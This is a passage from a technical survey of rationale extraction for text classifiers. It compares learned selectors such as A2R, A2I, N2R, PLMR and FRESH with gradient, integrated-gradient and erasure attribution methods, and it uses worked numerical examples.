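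Gradual change doesn't help either. Let π be the probability that the selector chooses sentence 1. For a fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight line in π:

adapted to sentence 1: π × 1 + (1 − π) × 20

adapted to sentence 2: π × 10 + (1 − π) × 2

If the predictor always adapts to the selector, the loss is the lower of the two lines at each value of π. As π increases from 0, the loss rises from 2 to 7.3 at π = 2/3, then falls to 1. Training that starts near π = 0 therefore returns to selecting sentence 2.

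Yu and colleagues prove that the loss is, in general, concave in the selector's probabilities, so the curve between two choices can bulge upwards but never sag. This shape can create traps but doesn't always, because a concave curve can also fall all the way from one end to the other.

Their remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor that receives every sentence, weighted by the selector's probabilities. A sentence with a weight of 0.1 still contributes a little, so this predictor can learn to use it before the selector gives it a high probability. The selector learns from the second predictor and from a penalty for disagreement between the two predictors. After training, only the predictor that receives the rationale is used, which preserves the exclusion guarantee.

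To test this, they caused interlocking on purpose. The first sentence of a beer review is usually about appearance, and it contains the marked words about aroma in only 0.5 per cent of the test reviews. They trained the predictor on first sentences alone for 10, 15 or 20 passes through the data, and then trained the whole system as usual:

| Aspect and passes | Basic selector, token F1 | Basic selector, first sentence chosen | A2R, token F1 | A2R, first sentence chosen |
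|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 61.5 | 14.5% | 69.2 | 10.4% |
| Aroma, 15 | 49.3 | 31.2% | 51.7 | 35.7% |
| Aroma, 20 | 11.0 | 80.5% | 46.3 | 41.5% |
| Palate, 10 | 5.5 | 63.9% | 45.5 | 27.5% |
| Palate, 15 | 1.3 | 83.1% | 27.7 | 58.0% |
| Palate, 20 | 0.6 | 100.0% | 0.6 | 97.0% |

This is hard to detect from accuracy. Between 10 and 20 passes, the basic selector's accuracy on aroma fell only from 82.6 to 76.8 per cent, while its F1 fell by 50 points.

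A2R also fails on palate after 20 passes. When Yu and colleagues removed the disagreement penalty, leaving a soft-attention system that should not interlock, that system failed too. They suspect the predictor is by then so overconfident that it passes back almost no gradient.

In the setting where the basic selector falls to 11.0, Jiang and colleagues report an aroma F1 of 89.7 for YOFO, close to its 91.0 with ordinary training. This is probably because YOFO's classifier receives the full text in its first nine layers even when its gates choose badly, so it can unlearn its reliance on the first sentence. The comparison is somewhat uneven because YOFO uses BERT, while Yu and colleagues used small recurrent networks that choose one sentence per review. But BERT alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since selectors built on BERT usually do worse than recurrent ones.

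Interlocking also happens in ordinary training, without sabotage. When trained on aroma or palate, the basic selector chose sentences about the overall impression in more than a fifth of the reviews throughout its first seven passes.

### Correlations in the data and correlations from selection

A selector can also choose text that correlates with the label but isn't real evidence for it. Yu and colleagues tested this by adding a comma or a full stop to the start of each review, choosing the mark so that it matched the label 70, 75 or 80 per cent of the time. The marks were less reliable than the real evidence, but at 80 per cent the basic selector chose the first sentence in 99.9 per cent of the aroma reviews, and its F1 fell to 3.4, compared with 53.2 for A2R.

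In that test the misleading pattern was in the data. Liu and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that a selector can create such a pattern where the data have none. Nearly every review contains a full stop, so its presence doesn't help predict the label. Suppose that early in training a selector happens to pick a full stop from 60 per cent of the positive reviews and 40 per cent of the negative ones. If there are equal numbers of each, 60 per cent of the full stops that reach the predictor come from positive reviews. The predictor learns to treat a full stop as a weak sign of a positive review. The selector then lowers the loss by picking full stops from positive reviews more often, which strengthens the association.

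In probability terms, the pattern T is independent of the label Y in the full data, but not in the data that the selector g passes on:

P(Y | T) = P(Y), but P(Y | T, g) ≠ P(Y)

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a selector only on the length and contiguity penalties, without using the label. It kept about 10 per cent of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy on aroma, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58 per cent on the same fragments. They take the lower figure as evidence that the fragments contain little sentiment.

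This evidence is weaker than it looks. The 95 per cent is accuracy on the training reviews, and the predictor did much worse on new ones, so it probably memorised many of the fragments. Memorising is a danger with selectors, but it is a different problem from the predictor gradually coming to associate full stops with positive reviews. The 58 per cent may also be too low, because that predictor was trained only on full reviews.

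Their second test is more convincing. They train an extra network, the attacker, to choose words from a review that make the predictor give the wrong label. If the predictor treats full stops as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pick one from a negative review and get a positive prediction. This attack fails when the predictor relies on real praise, because a thoroughly negative review contains none. Against the standard system, the attacker succeeded very often.

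The remedy, called A2I, trains the predictor to give both classes a probability of 0.5 whenever it receives the attacker's words. With this training, the attacker's success rate fell to around 50 per cent. Token F1 improved over the standard system in all twelve comparisons on beer and hotel reviews, though each comparison used only one random seed.

Liu and colleagues show that mixed reviews do limited damage. The risk is that the attacker could pick genuine praise from a negative review, and the predictor would then learn to ignore praise. Suppose the attacker picks a positive phrase from negative reviews as often as the selector picks it from positive ones. The predictor's target for this phrase is then 1 in half of the cases and 0.5 in the other half, so its best output is 0.75, which still counts the phrase as positive, but less strongly.

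### Limits of the label loss

All these remedies keep the label loss as the selector's main guide. In theory, minimising it maximises the mutual information between the rationale Z and the label Y, which measures how much knowing Z reduces the uncertainty about Y:

I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before any words are known, and H(Y | Z) is what remains once the rationale is known. Liu, Deng and colleagues, in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information* (2025), point out that the label loss is the sum of two quantities:

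label loss = H(Y | Z) + predictor's error on Z

The second quantity measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the correct ones for those words. An excellent rationale can therefore have a high loss just because the predictor has rarely received similar text, which is the interlocking problem stated in terms of information theory.

They also measured how fast a selector narrows its choices. After about 100 passes through the beer reviews, its rationales changed by only about two tokens per review between one update and the next, so the predictor trained on very few alternatives. Choosing words at random gave the predictor more variety, but it learned almost nothing because most of the fragments were uninformative. Liu and colleagues compromise by making small random changes to each rationale before the predictor receives it.

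Even a perfect predictor would leave a second problem, which Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, call diminishing marginal returns. They give the example "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", in which either half is enough to show that the review is positive. Suppose each half adds 3 to the score for "positive", which a sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), turns into a probability:

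| Words kept | Score | Probability of "positive" | Label loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| One half | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| Both halves | 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The first half lowers the loss by 0.644 and the second by only 0.046, so training does little to push the selector towards the second half. Liu and colleagues checked this on real data by replacing some of the words that people had marked in beer reviews with random words from the same review. Once more than about 60 per cent of the marked words were in place, adding the rest barely improved the predictor's loss or accuracy.

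Whether this is a defect depends on what the rationale is for. Under Lei and colleagues' definition, a rationale has to be short and sufficient, and one half of that sentence is both. The weak incentive matters to someone who wants all the evidence, or who wants a high token F1 against human annotations that mark all of it. The incentive is weak only when the words are interchangeable. With "not clean", adding the second word can improve the prediction more than adding the first. The problem isn't specific to selectors, because YOFO and MARE train on the same label loss.

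Their alternative, N2R, removes the label loss from the selector's objective. The predictor still learns from labels, but the selector now minimises

−log ‖Enc(Z)‖

where Enc(Z) is the list of numbers by which the predictor represents the rationale, and ‖ ‖ is its length as a vector, the square root of the sum of squares. The idea comes from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. A trained network responds strongly to some directions in its input and hardly at all to others. If a layer passes on only the first of two numbers, the input (3, 1) produces a vector of length 3 and the input (1, 3) a vector of length 1. Words that the predictor has learned to use should therefore give longer vectors than words it ignores.

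In the experiment with replaced words, the vector length grew even faster as the last marked words were added. N2R improved token F1 over the standard system by 1.8 to 6.2 points on four aspects of beer and hotel reviews, and using both objectives together improved it by 2.7 to 8.7 points. The label loss gives the stronger signal early in training and the vector length does later, which would explain why the combination works best.

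A weakness of the new objective is that it rewards whatever the predictor has learned to use. If the predictor has learned to use hyphens, a hyphen could also produce a long vector.

### Pruning tokens inside a pre-trained selector

Small recurrent networks have, surprisingly, usually made better selectors than BERT. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Libing Yuan, Shuaibo Hu and colleagues report that the basic system's token F1 for aroma was 44.9 with a three-layer recurrent network and 32.0 with BERT. They also found that in 47.7 per cent of the test reviews, the BERT system predicted correctly from a nearly meaningless rationale, which they defined as one that contained at most a fifth of the marked words and was at least 30 per cent punctuation, pronouns and similar filler.

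Yuan and colleagues blame the similarity of tokens' hidden states in BERT's last layer, the same effect that Jiang and colleagues suspect in YOFO's late deletions. Yuan and colleagues measured it by computing the variance of each hidden-state dimension across a text's tokens and adding up the results. In BERT and two related models, the total was far smaller in the last layer than in earlier ones. A selector that uses the last layer therefore has to choose between tokens whose hidden states are almost the same.

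PLMR uses the first seven layers of one BERT as the selector and the remaining five as the predictor. The selector's last two layers contain gates much like YOFO's, with a linear schedule for the target share. The mask from layer 7 is the rationale.

This gives almost the same layers that worked best for YOFO. Moving the split earlier or later lowered F1, and two pruning layers did much better than one. BERT-large, which has 24 layers, needed three pruning layers.

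PLMR also tries to keep the predictor from adapting to bad rationales. During training, the predictor classifies both the rationale and the full text, and an extra term penalises the system when the rationale's loss is higher than the full text's. Removing this regularisation lowered token F1 by only 1.8 to 4.5 points, so most of PLMR's advantage over earlier BERT selectors comes from where and how it prunes.

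It is less clear whether PLMR keeps the exclusion guarantee. Its equations apply the final mask to the original text, as in any selector. But its predictor is the upper layers of the same BERT, and it takes hidden states as input when predicting from the full text. If it also takes hidden states when predicting from the rationale, the kept tokens carry information from words that the gates later dropped, which is the same leak as in YOFO.

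### Self-training in a single model

Brinner and Zarrieß avoid the joint training in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* by using a single model. It classifies the full text and also serves as the selector, predictor and complement predictor, which are separate models in the 2019 design.

In its first pass, the model outputs class probabilities and, for every class, a mask with values between 0 and 1. Each word i has a weight wᵢ and a width σᵢ, and a word's mask value depends on its neighbours:

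mⱼ = sigmoid( Σᵢ wᵢ × exp(−d(i, j)² / σᵢ) )

Here d(i, j) is the distance between words i and j. Suppose "filthy" has a weight of 4 and a width of 2, while the words around it have weights of −1 and widths close to zero. The mask value is 0.98 for "filthy", 0.81 for the word next to it and 0.39 for the word after that. A penalty encourages large widths, so the mask tends to cover whole phrases.

The model then builds two altered texts for the correct class by blending each word's embedding with an uninformative one, such as padding. In the first text, words with lower mask values are blended more. In the second, words with higher mask values are blended more. The model classifies both texts in a second pass. The loss is low if the first text still leads to the correct class and the second gives that class only a small probability. Because the blending is continuous, training needs neither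 random draws nor REINFORCE.

In the second pass, the gradient changes only how the model marks words, not how it classifies the altered texts. The classifier therefore never learns from rationales, so it can't learn a code. It also can't interlock, because a bad mask doesn't affect what it learns. On film reviews, the model's classification F1 was 0.975, compared with 0.965 for an ordinary classifier and 0.930 for a two-network system.

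The same choice has two drawbacks. The model can use any word in the text, so the exclusion guarantee no longer holds. The classifier also never trains on blended embeddings, so the masks depend on how it responds to unfamiliar input. Brinner and Zarrieß expect the resulting errors to differ from text to text and so cancel out over the training set. This is plausible for random errors, but not for a consistent one, such as a tendency to predict "negative" whenever much of the text is blank.

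Separate masks for each class are useful when a text belongs to several classes. Most selectors produce one rationale per text, so a reader can't tell which class each part supports.

### Learning from a stronger selector

Small networks have the most trouble with joint training, since the selector needs a good predictor to learn from and the predictor needs a good selector. In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Jiayi Dai and Randy Goebel let a small system, the student, learn from a larger one that they have already trained, the teacher. The student's loss is

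α × own loss + (1 − α) × (λ × difference in word choice + τ² × difference in class probabilities)

The student's own loss is the usual label loss plus a length penalty. Of the other two terms, one compares the student's selector with the teacher's on each word, and the other compares their predictors on each class. The student therefore gets a separate training signal for every word, rather than only the label's single signal for the whole review.

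The temperature τ of the Gumbel-softmax falls from 5 to 0.1 during training. At first the teacher's choices are soft, so a word might count as 55 per cent kept, and the student learns rough preferences. By the end, the teacher's choices are close to zero or one.

Dai and Goebel used film reviews from the website IMDB, and all the systems that select words kept about 10 per cent of the text:

| Model | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, rationale only | Accuracy, rationale only, with teacher |
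|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base (teacher) | 91.4% | 91.2% | – |
| BERT Small | 88.9% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| BERT Mini | 87.7% | 86.3% | 89.2% |

With a teacher, both students did better on a tenth of the text than they had on all of it. Dai and Goebel suggest that the teacher's rationales contain strong patterns that the small models miss on their own. But the small models that classified the full text had no teacher, so part of the gain may come from imitating a better model's class probabilities rather than from the choice of words.

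They judge rationales by accuracy alone and reject agreement with human marks as a standard. They argue that if a model predicts cancer from the name of the hospital in a radiology report, the hospital's name is the right rationale, and readers who see it will know not to trust the prediction. This is a good argument against using plausibility to measure faithfulness, but accuracy isn't a good measure of rationales either, because a selector that leaks the label through hyphens or word positions can also be highly accurate.

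Dai and Goebel acknowledge that selectors can develop such codes, and expect a teacher to make it harder for the student to develop its own. But a student that copies the teacher's choices word by word would also copy any code the teacher uses, so somebody has to check the teacher's rationales first.

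## Rationales from gradients and from erasing words in a trained classifier

Token deletion and learned selectors both require training a new model. Someone who wants to explain a prediction from an existing classifier needs a method that leaves the classifier unchanged. The main options are to compute gradients or to erase words.

### Plain gradients and gradient times input

The plain gradient measures how the predicted class's output f(x) responds to the token embeddings while the network's parameters stay fixed. For token i with embedding xᵢ:

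gᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

The output can be the class probability or the class score before the softmax. In the base size of BERT, gᵢ is a list of 768 numbers, one per embedding dimension, and ranking the tokens requires reducing this list to a single score. Common choices are the sum of the absolute values (the L1 norm), the square root of the sum of squares (the L2 norm) and the mean. Gradient times input instead multiplies the gradient by the embedding and adds up the results:

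score of token i = gᵢ · xᵢ = Σⱼ gᵢⱼ xᵢⱼ

The choice can reverse the ranking, as a toy example with three embedding dimensions shows:

| | "filthy" | "sheets" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 1, 2) | (2, 1, 1) |
| Gradient | (0.3, −0.4, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
| L1 norm | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| L2 norm | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Mean | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | −0.10 | 0.40 |

Gradient norms measure how sensitive the output is to a token, but they are never negative, so they can't show whether the token supports the prediction or counts against it. Gradient times input can be positive or negative, and it estimates how much the output would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero, assuming the output changes linearly. The mean gradient is hard to justify as a score because large positive and negative values cancel out.

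*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert et al., 2021) gives a real example of such disagreement. The paper applies four common methods to a BERT model's prediction for one film-review sentence. The L2 norm of the gradient gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, while gradient times input gave it the lowest. A developer would learn little from these scores about whether the model relies on actors' names.

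### Saturation and integrated gradients

Gradients describe only small changes, which is a problem when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its value is 1, but its gradient and gradient times input are both 0. Both methods therefore assign x no importance, although f would be 0 if x were 0. A classifier can behave similarly when a review contains more than enough evidence for its label.

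Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input b that stands for missing information. It moves in a straight line from b to the real input x and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the path is x = 2α. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in f. The method also handles the earlier case of two interchangeable words, where the score was min(1, a + b). With a baseline that contains neither word, each word gets 0.5.

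In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(b)

Software replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points. In the example, 10 points give 0.8 and 100 points give 0.98, if the gradient at the bend is counted as zero. Sundararajan and colleagues advise adding up the attributions and using more points if the total is wrong. They usually needed 20 to 300 points, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

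Completeness fixes the total credit but not how to divide it among tokens, so giving every token an equal share would also satisfy it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add conditions, such as giving no credit to an input that never affects the output. These conditions still leave some choice. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁. Shapley values, which average each input's effect over all the orders in which the inputs could be added, give both inputs 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective".

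They relied on such conditions because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model. This was reasonable, but a method can satisfy all the conditions and still depend on how the model behaves on strange inputs along the path.

For text, the formula gives one value per embedding dimension. Summing these values into a token score preserves completeness, but taking their norm does not. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the sum for this reason. In that paper, a negative score means that a prompt token makes the model's eventual output less likely.

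### Choosing a baseline for text

A black image is a natural baseline for pictures, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline in which every embedding is zero. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a word of the least possible importance.

A zero baseline has not worked well for transformers. When Bastings and colleagues used one with BERT, integrated gradients did exactly as well as gradient times input in all nine tests, so the extra computation did not help. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that in large language models, the part of the path near zero is unlike any real input and has very large gradients, which dominate the total. Normalisation layers probably contribute to this. They rescale a token's vector to a standard size, so halving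 the vector doubles the gradient through the layer.

The main alternatives are BERT's padding and mask symbols. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for the mask symbol because BERT learned to fill it with all kinds of words, whereas the untrained embedding of the padding symbol could happen to lie close to a particular word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask symbol, but suggests the opposite problem with padding, namely that training may have changed its embedding. It supports the choice by measuring a model's output on texts made up entirely of one symbol, where a good baseline should give a value near zero:

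| Maximum length | 1 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, mask symbols | 1.36 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Output, padding symbols | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 1.12 |

The mask symbol is clearly closer to neutral here, except in very short texts. But a neutral output at the baseline doesn't guarantee sensible gradients between the baseline and the input, because a vector halfway between the mask symbol and "filthy" doesn't represent any word. Fine-tuning on document labels also doesn't normally use mask symbols, so the classifier's response to them is partly accidental.

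*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask symbol as the baseline for a model that processed masked text throughout training, which is the best case for this baseline. It points out that models trained only to predict the next word have no comparable symbol. They can use an average embedding instead, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that an average may be unlike any real input. It also describes drawing many baselines from the training data and averaging the attributions, which measures importance relative to ordinary texts instead of an artificial blank.

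Special symbols need separate treatment. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) leaves the classification, separator and padding symbols unchanged in the baseline. These symbols then receive zero attribution, so the words account for the whole difference in output between the input and the baseline.

### From scores to a rationale

A list of scores becomes a rationale only after someone sets a rule for which tokens to keep. Software usually first adds up the scores of the pieces of each word. Suppose the results for one sentence are:

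| the | room | was | filthy | and | the | sheets | were | dirty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Keeping the three highest-scoring words gives "filthy", "sheets" and "dirty". Keeping the three consecutive words with the highest total score gives "room was filthy", which total 0.65. Keeping every word that scores above 0.3 gives "filthy" and "dirty". The consecutive words are easier to read, but they miss the complaint about the sheets.

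Each rule needs a number, which researchers often take from human marks. *Learning to Explain* (2026) first drops words with negative scores, then keeps as many words as people marked on average in the training texts, which is three for film-review sentences and nine for a hate-speech dataset. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) keeps words above a threshold tuned for the best word-level F1 on separate development data. Both procedures use human marks much as YOFO does to set its target share, so attribution methods aren't free of supervision either when they have to produce a rationale.

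### Choosing the length and scoring method for each text

George Chrysostomou and Nikolaos Aletras set these choices separately for each text, without human marks. Their method in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* assumes that the best rationale is the one whose removal changes the classifier's output the most. For a given scoring method, it finds the length in four steps:

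1. Score all the tokens.
2. For each length k from 1 up to a limit N, mask the k highest-scoring tokens.
3. Run the classifier on the masked text and measure how far its class probabilities move from those for the full text.
4. Keep the length with the largest change.

Suppose the classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being negative:

| Words masked | Probability of "negative" | Change |
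|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The rationale has only three words because the fourth counted against the prediction, and also masking that word makes the change smaller. The method can therefore stop before the limit.

Chrysostomou and Aletras use the same comparison to choose the scoring method. They try six, including attention, gradient times input and integrated gradients, and keep the rationale whose removal changes the output most. They can also choose this way between separate tokens and a continuous run. They mainly measure the change in output with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities of all the classes, but other measures did about as well.

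Average rationale length fell from the 20 per cent limit to 16 per cent on film-review sentences and news articles, and from 10 to 7 per cent on medical abstracts. The extra computation is manageable. Trying every length up to 20 per cent of a 300-token text takes 60 passes per scoring method, but trying lengths in steps of 2 per cent takes 10. On long texts, the larger steps made the procedure about seven times faster, with similar results.

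The method chooses rationales by nearly the same quantity that comprehensiveness measures, so good comprehensiveness scores are only weak evidence for it. It also depends on the classifier handling text with missing words sensibly, and the length limit can cut a rationale short. With a limit of 20 per cent, a fixed-length rationale for "It's just incredibly dull" contained only "incredibly". The flexible method returned "incredibly dull" only after Chrysostomou and Aletras doubled the limit.

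### Leaving out one word at a time

Erasure measures a word's effect directly, by removing it and running the classifier again:

score of token i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied this idea to words, embedding dimensions and units inside the network. They also used reinforcement learning to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the predicted class.

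Their importance measure differs slightly from the formula above in that it divides the change in −log p(correct class) by the original value, according to the survey *Sequential Interpretability* (2020). This exaggerates small changes in very confident predictions. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 scores 9.5, while a fall from 0.90 to 0.50 scores only 5.6. The plain difference in probability is easier to interpret.

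Leaving out one word at a time is closely related to gradient methods. Gradient times input approximates the effect of replacing a token's embedding with zero. Sequential integrated gradients (2023) uses a separate baseline for each word, with a mask symbol in that word's place and the rest of the text intact. By completeness, the word's attributions, summed over embedding dimensions, exactly equal the difference between the output for the full text and the output with that word masked. Masking the word directly gives the same score with less computation.

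Exact erasure takes one pass per word. *AttriBoT* (2024) derives the total computation for language models that answer questions from long documents, and it grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. A review of 150 tokens takes 150 extra passes over 149 tokens each, or 22,350 tokens in total. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) reduces the number of passes by giving each token a continuous deletion value, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (deleted). It estimates most of the scores from the derivatives of the output with respect to these values, and computes only the most uncertain scores exactly. It applies the values through attention masks, much as YOFO does with its gates.

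Removing one word at a time also misses interchangeable words such as "filthy" and "disgusting", so two common methods remove several words at once. LIME deletes random sets of words, fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are present, and uses the model's coefficients as the scores. Shapley value sampling adds the words in random orders and averages the change in output each one causes. This takes about 3,750 passes through the classifier for a 150-token review with 25 orders.

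### Searching for a set of words

The most direct approach is to search for the smallest set of words that preserves the prediction, but De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) argue in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* that even a perfect search can mislead. They trained a small network to decide whether a sequence of digits contains more 8s than 1s. The network was over 99 per cent accurate, so it must have counted both digits. But when a sequence has more 8s, a single 8 gives the same answer as the full sequence, so the search returns one 8 and discards everything else. De Cao and colleagues use the term hindsight bias for the mistake of assuming that the network ignored a word because its prediction stays the same without it.

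Their own method, DiffMask, trains small networks to predict a mask from the hidden states of a fixed classifier. Each layer's network votes on whether to keep a token, and the votes multiply, as in YOFO:

zᵢ = vᵢ⁽⁰⁾ × vᵢ⁽¹⁾ × … × vᵢ⁽ˡ⁾

Unlike YOFO, DiffMask then replaces the dropped tokens with a learned baseline vector and runs the classifier again from the first layer, so the dropped tokens can't affect the second run's output. Training minimises the number of tokens kept while holding that output close to the first run's.

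In the digit task, the networks cannot discard any digits at the embedding layer, because no digit's state there depends on which two digits the question is about. After the next layer, they correctly discard everything except the 8s and 1s. In a 24-layer question-answering model, an irrelevant hotel name was not discarded until layers 13 to 16. But by the last layers the hidden states may already contain the answer, so networks that use them could have the same hindsight as the search.

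*What You Read is What You Classify* also trains a separate network to produce masks for a fixed classifier. Both methods need extra training but can then explain new texts quickly.

### Optimising a mask for one text

Brinner and Zarrieß instead fit a new mask to every text. Their method, MaRC, from *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, gives each word a value λ between 0 and 1 and blends its embedding with that of a padding symbol, b. It builds two texts:

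kept text = λx + (1 − λ)b

removed text = (1 − λ)x + λb

The optimiser then adjusts the mask, but not the classifier, to minimise

−log p(class | kept text) + log p(class | removed text) + (average λ)² − 1.2 × average of log σ

The first term makes the kept text sufficient for the prediction, and the second ensures that the removed text doesn't help with it. The third favours short rationales. In the last term, σ is the width over which a word influences its neighbours' mask values. Brinner and Zarrieß later used the same formula for this influence in self-training. Larger widths lower the loss and produce longer phrases.

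To see how the first three terms trade off, suppose a review has five words, and the widths are the same for both masks:

| Words kept | p(class), kept text | p(class), removed text | Average λ | First three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "filthy" | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.16 − 1.20 + 0.04 = −1.00 |
| "filthy sheets" | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.08 − 1.61 + 0.16 = −1.37 |

The longer rationale has the lower loss, mainly because it leaves less evidence in the removed text. The second term has no lower limit, while the length term can never exceed 1. Lowering the probability for the removed text from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the loss by 2.3, more than the penalty for keeping the entire text. MaRC therefore strongly favours complete rationales over short ones.

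With the published starting values, a word in the middle of a text begins with a mask value of about 0.95, so the search starts from an almost intact text. At each step, MaRC adds a little random noise to both texts and sets a random 5 per cent of the mask values to zero and another 5 per cent to one. This discourages masks that depend on one particular mix of embeddings. MaRC processes texts too long for BERT in overlapping segments.

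Brinner and Zarrieß justify using the padding symbol by saying that models learn to treat it as uninformative. This argument is weak if the software blocks attention to padding during training. They also chose the settings by how coherent the highlighted passages looked on validation reviews. This is a sensible way to produce readable rationales, but it favours plausibility, and a mask that looks right to a person may not match what the classifier used.

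The result is still a list of scores between 0 and 1. To turn it into a rationale, Brinner and Zarrieß fit a regression that uses the share of a review's words scoring above 0.1 to predict how much of the review people marked. For each review, they fit it on the other marked reviews in the test set. They do this for every method, so the comparison is fair, but all the methods benefit from human marks.

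### Differences from deletion learned during training

MaRC and YOFO both learn masks by gradient descent and penalise long rationales, but they optimise different things. MaRC adjusts one mask for one text and discards it afterwards. YOFO adjusts gates that all texts share, along with the classifier itself. This changes the cost of each explanation:

| Method | Work to explain a 150-token review | Classifier |
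|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input | 1 pass and 1 gradient computation | Unchanged |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 50 passes and 50 gradient computations | Unchanged |
| Leaving out one word | 151 passes | Unchanged |
| MaRC | Hundreds of passes and gradient computations | Unchanged |
| DiffMask, after training its mask networks | 1 pass plus the small networks | Unchanged |
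| YOFO, after training | 1 pass | Trained together with the gates |

MaRC takes two to three minutes per text with BERT on modern hardware. That is fast enough for investigating a few disputed decisions but far too slow for explaining every review on a website, where YOFO's single pass is an advantage.

The methods also explain different models. Gradients and erasure scores describe a classifier already in use. YOFO adds gates and trains again, which produces a different classifier that may rely on different words even if it is equally accurate. Its rationales therefore can't explain the earlier model's decisions. This matters much less for a new system, where nobody is committed to a particular classifier.

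Fitting each mask separately has a drawback too, because the optimiser can exploit any odd response the classifier has to that one text. When De Cao and colleagues fitted DiffMask to single examples, its masks resembled those from the exhaustive search and had the same hindsight bias. Gates shared across thousands of reviews can't adapt as easily to individual texts.

### FRESH

Attribution scores can also help train a system that reads only the rationale. FRESH, from *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* by Sarthak Jain and colleagues, does this in three stages:

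1. Train an ordinary classifier, the support model, on full texts with document labels.
2. Score the tokens in every text with any attribution method, and extract the top tokens or the best run.
3. Train a new classifier, the predictor, on the extracted text alone.

The extractor in the second stage can be a simple rule or a network trained to imitate that rule. Jain and colleagues found that imitating the rule didn't improve the results. Unlike the rule, the network can also learn from human marks, which helped slightly on medical abstracts but not on reading comprehension.

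The predictor in FRESH receives only the rationale, so the rest of the text cannot affect its prediction, as with a learned selector. This holds even if the scores poorly explain the support model. Jain and colleagues can therefore use attention weights, despite their problems as explanations. They take the weights from the classification token to every other token in the second-to-last layer, average them over attention heads and sum the weights of each word's pieces.

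Separate training also avoids interlocking, because the extractor never adapts to the predictor. The results vary much less between training runs as a consequence. On film-review sentences, the classification F1 of Lei and colleagues' system ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 over five random seeds when it kept separate tokens. FRESH with attention scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.82. The average F1 for the best version of each system, all built on BERT-type models, was:

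| Texts | Share kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues' system | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Medical abstracts | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH performs nearly as well as using the full text, except on film-review sentences, which average 17 words. A fifth of such a sentence is only three or four words, which leaves little room for context.

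FRESH doesn't reward the support model for passing the label to the predictor in code, so the deliberate-looking codes of joint training are unlikely, though accidental ones are still possible. If the support model happens to attend to full stops more often in negative reviews, the predictor can learn that a full stop means a bad review, as in Liu and colleagues' example.

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't explain why it extracted a particular passage or how the predictor uses it. It also doesn't explain the support model, since the predictor is a separate classifier with its own parameters. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) tested FRESH with several scoring methods and found that the predictor's accuracy depended on the method. With DeepLift, which compares the network's activations with those for a reference input,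 the predictor reached an F1 of 97.1 on Yelp reviews, slightly above the 96.9 for a model given the full text.

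## Agreement with human rationales compared

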